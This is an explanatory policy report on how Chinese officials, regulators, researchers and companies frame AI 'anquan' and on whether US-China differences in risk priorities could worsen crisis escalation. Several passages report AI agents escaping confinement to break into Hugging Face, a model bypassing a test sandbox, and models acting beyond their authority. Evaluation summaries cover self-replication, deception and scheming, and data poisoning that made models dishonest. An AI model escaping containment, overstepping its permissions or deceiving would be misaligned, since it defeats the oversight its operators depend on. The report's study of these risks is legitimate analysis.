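# China's approach to AI safety: what remains uncertain, and whether it could raise the risk of escalation with the United States

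## What do "safety" and "escalation" mean in this debate?

China and the United States build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and are military rivals with nuclear weapons. China's approach to AI safety, meaning the doctrine, rules, research and company practice by which people in China try to prevent harm from AI, therefore matters outside China. Which AI risks Chinese officials take seriously or dismiss affects how they would act if an AI system did damage across a border or during a military crisis.

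In September 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese summary of the meeting said that AI "must be kept under human control". An American researcher who worries about runaway machines could agree with that statement, and so could an official whose job is to stop chatbots from discussing Tiananmen Square. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asked whose control is meant. The two governments may not have the same risks in mind.

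### One Chinese word for safety and security

English has separate words for safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from people who intend harm. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, and readers infer the meaning from context. The Chinese government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) uses *anquan* twice in a single sentence, once for the people and once for politics. The official English version translates these as "the safety of the people" and "political security," although nothing in the Chinese marks a change of meaning.

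The vocabulary alone explains little, since German *Sicherheit* has the same double sense and Germans still distinguish accidents from attacks. The ambiguity matters because a Chinese regulator can write one rule about "AI *anquan*" that an engineer and a propaganda official will each take to be about their own concern.

One example is a standard released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services. Alex Colville described it for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. Developers must filter their training data and then "red-team" the model, which means asking it awkward questions to see whether the answers are acceptable. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. If *anquan* means safety, this is ordinary quality control, and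 an American lab would recognise most of it.

If *anquan* means security, the same procedure is a censorship system. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed, including "undermining national unity and social stability". A companion set of sample questions, which one of the bodies behind the standard helped write, treats Taiwan's democratization as a case of undermining national unity. Colville asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu about this and got the answer that there was no such thing as a democratization process in Taiwan, which counts as safe under the standard.

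In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risks. But ten of the 17 also contributed to the CAC standard, so Colville read the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. That seems too strong. No company can legally launch a model in China without passing the CAC's tests, so every serious developer has a reason to help write them, whatever its other concerns. The overlap shows that these signatories knew the political meaning of "safety", but not that it was the only meaning they had in mind.

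Other evidence suggests that *anquan* can also refer to public safety. In 2024 a major Party decision called for a system of AI *anquan* supervision, in a passage on public security and public safety. A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project took this as the first reference at such a high level to AI safety in the sense of protecting the public rather than policing content. Some documents contain both meanings. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, includes "preventing loss of control" among the principles of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), and the preface warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control. According to a Korean analysis in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the framework also counts threats to ideological security as AI risks, along with supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export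 controls. Readers therefore have to work out what *anquan* means in each document from the risks it lists.

### Political security and overall national security

Those lists follow from a doctrine that Xi set out in April 2014, which Chinese officials call the overall (or "holistic") approach to national security. Its central idea is that all areas of security are connected. *China's National Security in the New Era*, a government paper, names 20 domains that the doctrine covers, from the military and nuclear affairs to food, culture, the deep sea and AI.

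The doctrine's stated purpose is the people's safety, but its root is political security, meaning the protection of the Communist Party's rule and the socialist political system. Officials are to put political security ahead of the other domains. Anyone working on another domain is to approach it from the standpoint of political security and keep non-political risks from turning into political ones.

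Suppose an AI system fails in a provincial hospital and patients die. An engineer would call this an accident and want to know the cause. Under the doctrine, officials must also ask whether public anger could turn against the Party, so they have as much official reason to manage the news as to fix the software. The white paper describes the Party, the people and the country as an inseparable whole, which implies that these aims cannot conflict. An outsider would question that assumption, because publicity about a failure can save lives elsewhere while embarrassing the government.

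Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the doctrine to AI in September 2026. His first concern, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, was that "hostile forces" would use forged video, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up division. Lee concludes that the two countries are having different arguments. Americans weigh safety against speed when they argue about how fast to build powerful models that nobody can test well. In China the main tension is between control and speed, or how fast AI can spread through the economy without loosening the Party's command of information and social order.

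Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, sees a smaller gap between the two countries' views. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Lee and Tse may both be right, since two governments can recognise the same dangers but rank them differently. The ranking starts to matter when officials have to neglect one danger to deal with another, as they must in a crisis.

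### Frontier AI, loss of control and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change over time. How far China is from the frontier is disputed. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, called the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot "nearly as powerful" as those of the American leaders Anthropic and OpenAI. President Donald Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

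Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Chinese officials use the phrase for events of very different scales. The first version of the TC260 framework, from 2024, included the possibility that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Rules from May 2026 address smaller-scale "operational loss of control" in AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. CNA reported that the rules require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour.

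Small losses of control have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, researchers said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The large version seems remote to many people in Beijing. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggested that officials might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Chan offers a more technical reason: Chinese companies have less computing power, so they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. So when Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, it was unclear from the phrase alone how large an event he meant. In the following sections, "severe AI risks"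 means loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or large cyber attacks.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, modify and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. Openness has helped defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. But a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Openness also makes blame harder to assign, because an attack that runs on a Chinese open-weight model could come from anywhere.

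### Escalation and the words around it

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as the use of heavier weapons, attacks on new kinds of target, or the involvement of more countries. The three kinds of escalation differ in what the people who acted intended.

In deliberate escalation, a leader crosses a line on purpose. For instance, during a blockade of Taiwan, Chinese commanders might sink an American supply ship because they expect the shock to make the United States back off.

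Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't realize that the other side will see the act as an escalation. For example, American aircraft might bomb a radar on the Chinese coast to protect ships near Taiwan, without knowing that the radar also gives early warning of nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders might then mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear attack.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent that American spies sent into a Chinese port's network to copy files might spread to the power grid and shut it down.

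Different kinds of escalation call for different remedies. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the act look likely to fail or to bring unacceptable losses. The United States, for example, tries to deter an invasion of Taiwan by keeping forces that could sink a landing fleet in the Strait. Deterrence can work against deliberate escalation, but it can't stop an accident, and a threat issued just after one may make things worse. The usual remedy for inadvertent and accidental escalation is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as a hotline that reduces misreading without limiting anyone's weapons. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the new AI talks and incident channel as confidence-building measures.

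Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. It would be weak if the United States could blind China's early-warning radars and destroy most of its missiles in one strike, because Chinese leaders would have a reason to launch their missiles before losing them. American leaders who understood this would have a reason to strike first.

The security dilemma works more slowly. One side takes a step to protect itself, the other sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Cyber intrusion is the clearest case. American agents who enter a Chinese network only to learn whether an attack is coming gain the access they would need for sabotage, so China prepares for sabotage. AI already contributes to the dilemma. Chen named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure, and Chan notes that each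 country worries about the other's use of AI in cyber and military weapons.

### Two claims and a rival

Most work on AI and war between China and the United States concerns weapons and command. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the American defence think tank CNAS, identified five ways in which military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear threats, among them autonomous vehicles, surveillance and effects on decision-making. Two claims suggest that it also matters that the two governments rank AI's dangers differently.

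The first is that different safety priorities make crises harder to manage, because each government may fail to recognize what the other considers unacceptable. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A forged video of a Chinese leader is not on that list, though it belongs to the category that Chen put first. If such a video spread from American servers during a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese officials might see it as an attack on the state while American officials saw it as a prank. The other problem is secrecy. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a technology-policy analyst,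 argued that China's conduct over COVID-19 suggests it would withhold information after a major AI security incident. American officials would then have to guess what had happened, and might assume the worst in a crisis.

The second claim is that strong fear of AI could motivate an attack. If leaders believe that a rival's next system will escape human control or give the rival a permanent advantage, waiting looks more dangerous than acting, and they might sabotage or bomb the rival's programme while they still can. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and leaders who took that literally would find it hard to accept losing.

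The first of these claims implies that it would help if Chinese leaders came to share the American fear of runaway AI, because the two governments would at least be watching for the same events. The second implies that this change could be dangerous, because it would give a second nuclear power a motive to strike.

The opposing claim is that shared fear makes rivals more careful. Chan argues that national interest alone could bring the two governments to cooperate, since neither wants terrorists to use AI to create viruses, or autonomous systems to accidentally hack its companies. There is some precedent for this, as both governments affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Chan also expects mutual suspicion to make any agreement difficult.

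Fear of AI itself gives both governments a reason to slow down and warn each other, but a government that mainly fears the other side having AI has a reason to hurry, and perhaps to attack. Chinese and American officials express both fears, sometimes in the same speech.

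## Who in the Chinese state shapes AI policy, and which risks come first?

Several Chinese ministries and a Party office each handle part of AI policy, with no single agency in charge, and their officials earn credit for different things. Xi Jinping and the Party leadership, who oversee them, want both fast development and firm control, and have not said publicly which takes priority when the two conflict.

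The security minister puts threats to the Party's rule first in his ranking of AI risks, which is one of the most detailed that any Chinese official has published. But loss of control of AI has risen quickly as a concern. In November 2025 a state think tank rated it a medium-to-low priority, and a year later an essay in the Party's main theory journal described it as a possible threat to human survival. How much this shows about the leadership's beliefs depends on who wrote each text and for whom.

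### What each body is rewarded for

The CAC is the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, and it developed around controlling online information. It can expect blame if a chatbot tells millions of people something embarrassing about the Party, but would get little of the blame if AI sales grew slowly. The Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian espionage and counter-espionage, has even less to gain from fast adoption. Its job is to find foreign agents, leaks and threats to the regime, so it looks for those risks in AI.

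The National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology have the opposite incentive. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. It calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The planning commission coordinates the work, and the industry ministry oversees many of the companies that must carry it out. Superiors can easily judge officials against these targets, but it is much harder for them to credit an official whose decision to delay a launch prevented a disaster.

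The Ministry of Science and Technology plays a smaller role. Its trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions that do sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including algorithms that could sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. The rules let the ministry attach conditions to research but give it little reason to want less research done.

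The Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party, sets the line that all these bodies follow. The leadership has also avoided favoring one technical institution over the others. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* attributes this design to political pragmatism, because it let the government promote several voices without choosing between institutions that claim the same expertise. As a result, a foreign government with an urgent question about a Chinese model has no obvious single office to ask.

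### How far "control versus speed" goes

These incentives fit Lee's view that the main tension in China is between control and speed. Computer chips are an example. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, pointed out that Chinese labs want to buy chips from the American company Nvidia, but Chinese regulators forbid it because dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage. The ban protects the state's independence but leaves the labs with less computing power.

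The ministries do not seem to form two rival camps, one for control and one for speed. Even Chen Yixin, the security minister, supports faster technological development. According to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, the remedies in Chen's September 2026 essay include more research on chips and development software, shared pools of data and a national computing network. Chen counts China's technological lag as a security threat in itself, which makes speed partly a means of control. Fast adoption also gives the police new tools. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists six areas that the AI+ plan covers, and one of them is government, including law enforcement, public safety and the management of cyberspace.

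Officials from supposedly opposite camps also write documents together. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, but its 2025 report on AI safety governance had four authors, who came from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes a different pattern, which ChinaTalk summarises as "control, harness, govern". The Party first makes sure a new technology cannot weaken its control of information. For AI, Sheehan dates this phase from 2021 to 2023, when regulators addressed recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI. The state then spreads the technology through the economy, which is the purpose of AI+, and later turns to the social damage. Sheehan places China at the start of this last phase, with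 rules from April 2026 on human-like AI that address addiction and effects on minors. The internet followed the same pattern, with years of light regulation outside censorship before a crackdown on the big technology companies. Gewirtz expects something similar for AI.

If Sheehan is right, the state alternates between favoring control and favoring speed as much as rival factions push for one or the other, so a period of fast adoption is weak evidence of how strict the state will be two years later. This also fits what the specialist told the China Media Project in 2024, that the leadership had stopped seeing AI governance as mainly a matter of public opinion that it could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as a matter of national power.

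The two-camp picture fits worst on runaway AI, because neither camp has an obvious position on it. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told state television that AI posed five kinds of security risk. The second was that leaps in model capability were overturning the old approach to security and that extreme loss-of-control risks were emerging, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese technology site. Misuse came fourth and other countries' "technological hegemony" fifth. So an official of the content regulator gave loss of control more prominence than the industry ministry's think tank had nine months earlier. The CAC may believe the danger is real, but it also has a bureaucratic interest in saying so, since models that might escape control would need a regulator to supervise them.

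### Xi's statements on human control

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, a format in which the leaders hear from an expert and Xi then gives instructions. Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that it must be "safe, reliable and controllable". His audience was the leadership and, through the published summary, every official below it. Few Chinese statements carry more authority, but this one gives no basis for ranking the risks, and writers can fairly quote it to emphasize either risk or development. Zhang Xin, who quoted Xi's line in an opinion article for the state-run outlet Huanqiu, listed the risks as algorithmic bias, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical lapses and, last, technology out of control. Chen's essay, in Cowhig's translation, quotes a more optimistic passage from Xi's instructions, about advancing research,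 industry and applications, improving regulation, and keeping the initiative in both development and governance.

Xi devoted a speech to AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, lists the speech's four main points in order: openness and innovation, awareness of risk and "safe and controllable" AI, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. Xi also asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. According to The Straits Times, he said that authorities should watch both the risks within AI and those that follow from its use, and that AI should "always remain under human control".

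Saying that AI must always remain under human control seems to go a little further than the 2025 call for it to be safe, reliable and controllable, which could describe any well-made machine. The newer wording suggests that somebody thinks AI might not remain under control. But the audience in Shanghai was largely foreign, and the speech also served diplomatic aims. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed it. It also included a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security, which The Business Times connected with Chen's attack on technology controls. A speech that presents China as a responsible host and the United States as an obstructive rival would probably mention human control whether or not Xi was worried about it.

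Xi's side used the phrase again at the Washington meeting in September. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate, the Chinese record of that meeting is short and adds little.

The repetition helps officials who want money or staff for work on loss of control, because they can now quote Xi. It doesn't show how likely Xi thinks the danger is, or how much growth he would give up to avoid it. The leadership may not have settled these questions. Sheehan asked people involved in the September 2025 revision of the TC260 framework what the new language on loss of control meant, and they said it was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. In May 2026 Sheehan still described the government as undecided.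 His contacts gave conflicting reports of how Chinese officials reacted to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington that spring. Some found the officials dismissive, as if this were one more cyber problem, and others found them shaken.

### CAICT's ranking

The clearest Chinese ranking of AI risks comes from CAICT, a body much lower in the state hierarchy. The ranking appears in a report on AI safety that CAICT published on 24 November 2025 and that Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised. CAICT advises the industry ministry, writes standards and tests models, so its readers are mainly regulators and companies. It can influence what they do, but it does not set policy.

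CAICT scored risks on their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the underlying technology. Risks with severe consequences that already appear often in current systems get high priority, although CAICT gave no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do limited damage. CAICT gave "medium-low" priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It rated the severity of these risks as very high, but their near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for them.

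CAICT disagrees with people who rank runaway AI first mostly about its likelihood and partly about method, so its ranking is not a sign of indifference. An American who thought runaway AI unlikely in the next few years could fill in the same three boxes the same way. On method, CAICT's scheme lets low odds lower the ranking of an irreversible disaster. Some risk analysts would say that such a disaster deserves priority even at low odds, because there is no second chance to learn from it.

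It also means that the ranking should change when the odds do, and the odds have changed. The report came out before Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October 2026 Hu Naying, a deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote *AI越界警示* (2026), an article on AI overstepping its bounds, for a daily newspaper that Xinhua publishes. Hu reported that CAICT had reproduced some of the behaviour in its own tests, and argued that the risk was shifting from harmful content to models that act beyond their authority. Hu wrote that there was still time to act before the problem spread and that highly autonomous models needed independent testing before release, but that these incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. Hu didn't offer a new ranking, but by the logic of the old one, "medium-low" would be hard to defend for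 this kind of overreach, even if CAICT still regards full loss of control as remote.

The 2025 ranking is good evidence of what a well-informed technical body close to the industry ministry thought at the time, but we can't infer much from it about what Xi thinks now.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC manages. Chen signed it as both minister and Party secretary of the Ministry of State Security. The readers are internet and security officials, and companies that want to know what those officials care about. The essay opens with a long account of Xi's views on AI, under eight headings, and then describes six risks. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, reproduces most of the passage on risks.

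| Chen's order | Risk | What Chen has in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Political security | Fake video, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours, in a country with over 500 million users of AI products |
| 2 | Cyber attack | Models that find flaws in bulk and chain them into complex attacks, with AI fighting AI |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies who mine data, Chinese users who feed sensitive material to foreign AI products, and open-source agents that outsiders can hijack |
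| 4 | Technological monopoly | Export controls, company blacklists and closed systems that hold other countries back |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned training data, unclear liability and laws that lag behind |
| 6 | Warfare | AI that fuses intelligence, supports decisions and identifies targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

None of the six headings mentions loss of control. The closest example is an agent hijacked by a human intruder, under the third heading. Most of the other headings also concern harm that people or governments could do with AI. The fifth comes closer to describing risks that don't involve an adversary, but it concerns bias, liability and trust.

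Chen, the minister who runs the security service, put political security first, as the overall national security doctrine requires of officials. That ranking therefore mainly confirms that the doctrine applies to AI. His choice of the items below it is more informative, because the doctrine leaves that choice open. He listed foreign models, foreign spies and foreign export controls.

Emphasis also varies with the occasion. Chen had also published a long essay in Qiushi in April 2026, and MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) highlighted its warning that military AI was becoming a key front between the great powers. Chen's September essay, written for a CAC magazine, put warfare last of six risks. It seems more likely that this order reflects the CAC's remit than that Chen had become less worried about warfare in five months.

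Chen's proposed remedies point to an enforcement programme: a national platform to supervise AI security, better early warning, and regular guidance to companies and government departments, all under Party leadership. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented this to foreign readers as a call to quickly create a comprehensive risk-control system. Such a platform might catch a dangerous model even if officials set it up for other reasons, but it is less clear whether they would use it to look for one.

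Chen gives biological weapons no heading either, and the CAICT report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance. In American debates, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is a standard example. Sheehan has suggested, calling the idea half-baked, that the Chinese state doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorists as the United States does, and that its paranoia is mostly about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the Party under Xi plans for the worst more obsessively than almost any other government, so the lower priority it gives these weapons must come from its assumptions about what AI adds to them. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing demonstration of what AI adds could change Chinese priorities fast. Those priorities may already be shifting. A State Council white paper on arms control from November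 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals increasingly prominent, though AI Safety in China cautions that this may only reflect a workshop on the subject that China had just co-hosted.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. The author, bylined Qing Yuan in English letters, describes familiar risks, including forged recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms whose errors could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing calls a further risk "even more alarming", writing that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints and that, during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and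 might even threaten human survival.

"Intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is a little looser, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean only a "burst" of intelligence. But the clause about human survival is hard to read in a weaker sense. Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

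The idea had appeared in China before. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of threats to human survival and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention the subject. Zhong's July 2026 commentary on Qiushi's website went further, retelling the Hugging Face break-in at length and describing the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips. But Zhong attributed the fear to foreigners such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, included a sceptic's view, and blamed the break-in on America's lax regulation. In November 2026 Qing asserted the danger directly in Qiushi's print journal.

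The passage was probably intentional, because *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on Qiushi's website (求是网), repeated it unchanged eleven days later. Editors at a Central Committee journal would not run such a sentence twice if they thought the leadership objected to it. But the leadership's permission is only weak evidence that it shares the view. The byline gives no post or institution, so outsiders cannot tell whether a senior office or a staff writer drafted the essay. Xi's July speech, which the essay quotes at length, discussed human control and risk, but the parts quoted in Qiushi do not mention extinction. Some readers therefore see the warning as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

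Qing doesn't propose slowing AI down. Two months earlier, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace, a foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering" would only disrupt global governance, and a China Daily editorial called the American appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, CNA reported. The Qiushi essay is similarly suspicious of American motives, accusing "individual countries" of turning AI into a security issue and cutting up its supply chain with export controls.

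The article's practical proposals are modest compared with its warning. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a part of the article that Qiushi's website ran separately, calls for safety red lines, monitoring and emergency response, and for AI that always stays under human control. But it proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It lists joint risk assessment, which bears much more directly on models that escape human constraints, among the fields where distrust between the great powers has made progress difficult.

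## What do Chinese researchers and companies do about severe AI risks?

The Qiushi essay called for safety red lines but didn't specify where to draw them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has been more specific, publishing thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing 31 models for those capabilities. In 2026 some Chinese companies also delayed a risky release or let outsiders test their models. Nearly all of this is voluntary, so a worrying test result changes little unless a company decides to act on it or officials respond with a rule.

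### The scientists and their association

A small group of well-connected experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, the group wanted a Chinese body that could join the same conversations and fit China's domestic politics. They launched the association in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

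The association can speak for China abroad on severe risks, including outside the United Nations, and advise the government. As of June 2025, unlike the British and American institutes, it had no apparent means of testing models itself, although some of its members run their own tests. It also imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues find it credible that the government supports the association, but suspect the main motive is a place in international discussions.

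Some of China's most senior scientists take the extinction argument seriously. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session, warned that summer that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference. AI Safety in China also noted that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led the World Internet Conference report that warned of threats to human survival.

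Others accept that AI is dangerous but give extinction less weight. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor, said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous general AI was 15 to 20 years away. Zhang was more immediately concerned about deception by models, unpredictable chains of failures among AI agents, and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang thought the threat of such misuse had already risen from "low" to "medium". Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wants countries to discuss AI's development opportunities within a framework of risk. AI Safety in China describes Wang as oriented toward applications and institutions.

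The timing seems to depend mainly on whether AI can improve itself. If AI systems can soon do most AI research, the danger Zheng describes could arrive well before Zhang's 15 years are up.

### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are earlier thresholds that warn when a model is getting close to one. The idea of yellow lines comes partly from the United States. An earlier paper from the laboratory, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), presented them as an extension of Anthropic's responsible scaling policies, under which more capable models need stronger safeguards.

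Biological weapons are an example of how the framework works. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework and is the source of the red line. The scenario in the second step is an illustration.

1. The developer picks an unacceptable outcome, in this case "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
2. The developer works out how a model could bring that outcome about. This depends on where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what the model would have to be able to do. One scenario might involve a public chatbot, an attacker with little laboratory experience, and a model that can find the mistake in a failed experiment.
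3. The developer sets a yellow line for the scenario and chooses tests of the ability that matters most. For biology, the framework uses question sets on hazardous knowledge and on laboratory work.
4. The test results put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. The zone determines the response. A green model can go into ordinary use with monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, for example with identity checks on users and filters on what they can ask. For a red model, the developer suspends development or release.
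6. The developer reduces the risk and evaluates the model again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to stop, and it usually has a commercial interest in going ahead.

The laboratory also tried the scheme on 18 Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported that none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

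For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. It said firmer claims would need more detailed study of the threats. This leaves unclear whether the models have met the trigger for more safeguards. A developer in a hurry could therefore wait for proof that safeguards were needed, rather than adding them as a precaution until someone showed they were unnecessary.

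A second round of tests, on 13 newer models, ended in January 2026. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that models could solve easy and moderately hard hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning. It also found that making 1 to 5% of the data used for further training flawed was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. When agents picked up unsafe habits as they worked, adding safety reminders to their instructions gave only superficial protection.

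Both rounds predate Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, so their reassuring results on hacking are out of date, though the laboratory's method may have held up better.

Open-weight models are a harder problem for the framework, because identity checks and filters only work while the developer controls access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document by Concordia and Z.ai, recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. It also recommends that developers test what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after further training, since a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Tse and colleagues think filtering hazardous material out of the data before training begins may be the most durable defence, because nobody can reactivate knowledge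 that a model never had, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

### What companies have promised and done

Chinese companies have signed several pledges. A newer version of the December 2024 safety pledge includes a request for companies to examine more closely how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The request includes no test, threshold or penalty, so it would be hard to show that a company had ignored it. In February 2026, 13 companies also signed commitments on AI agents.

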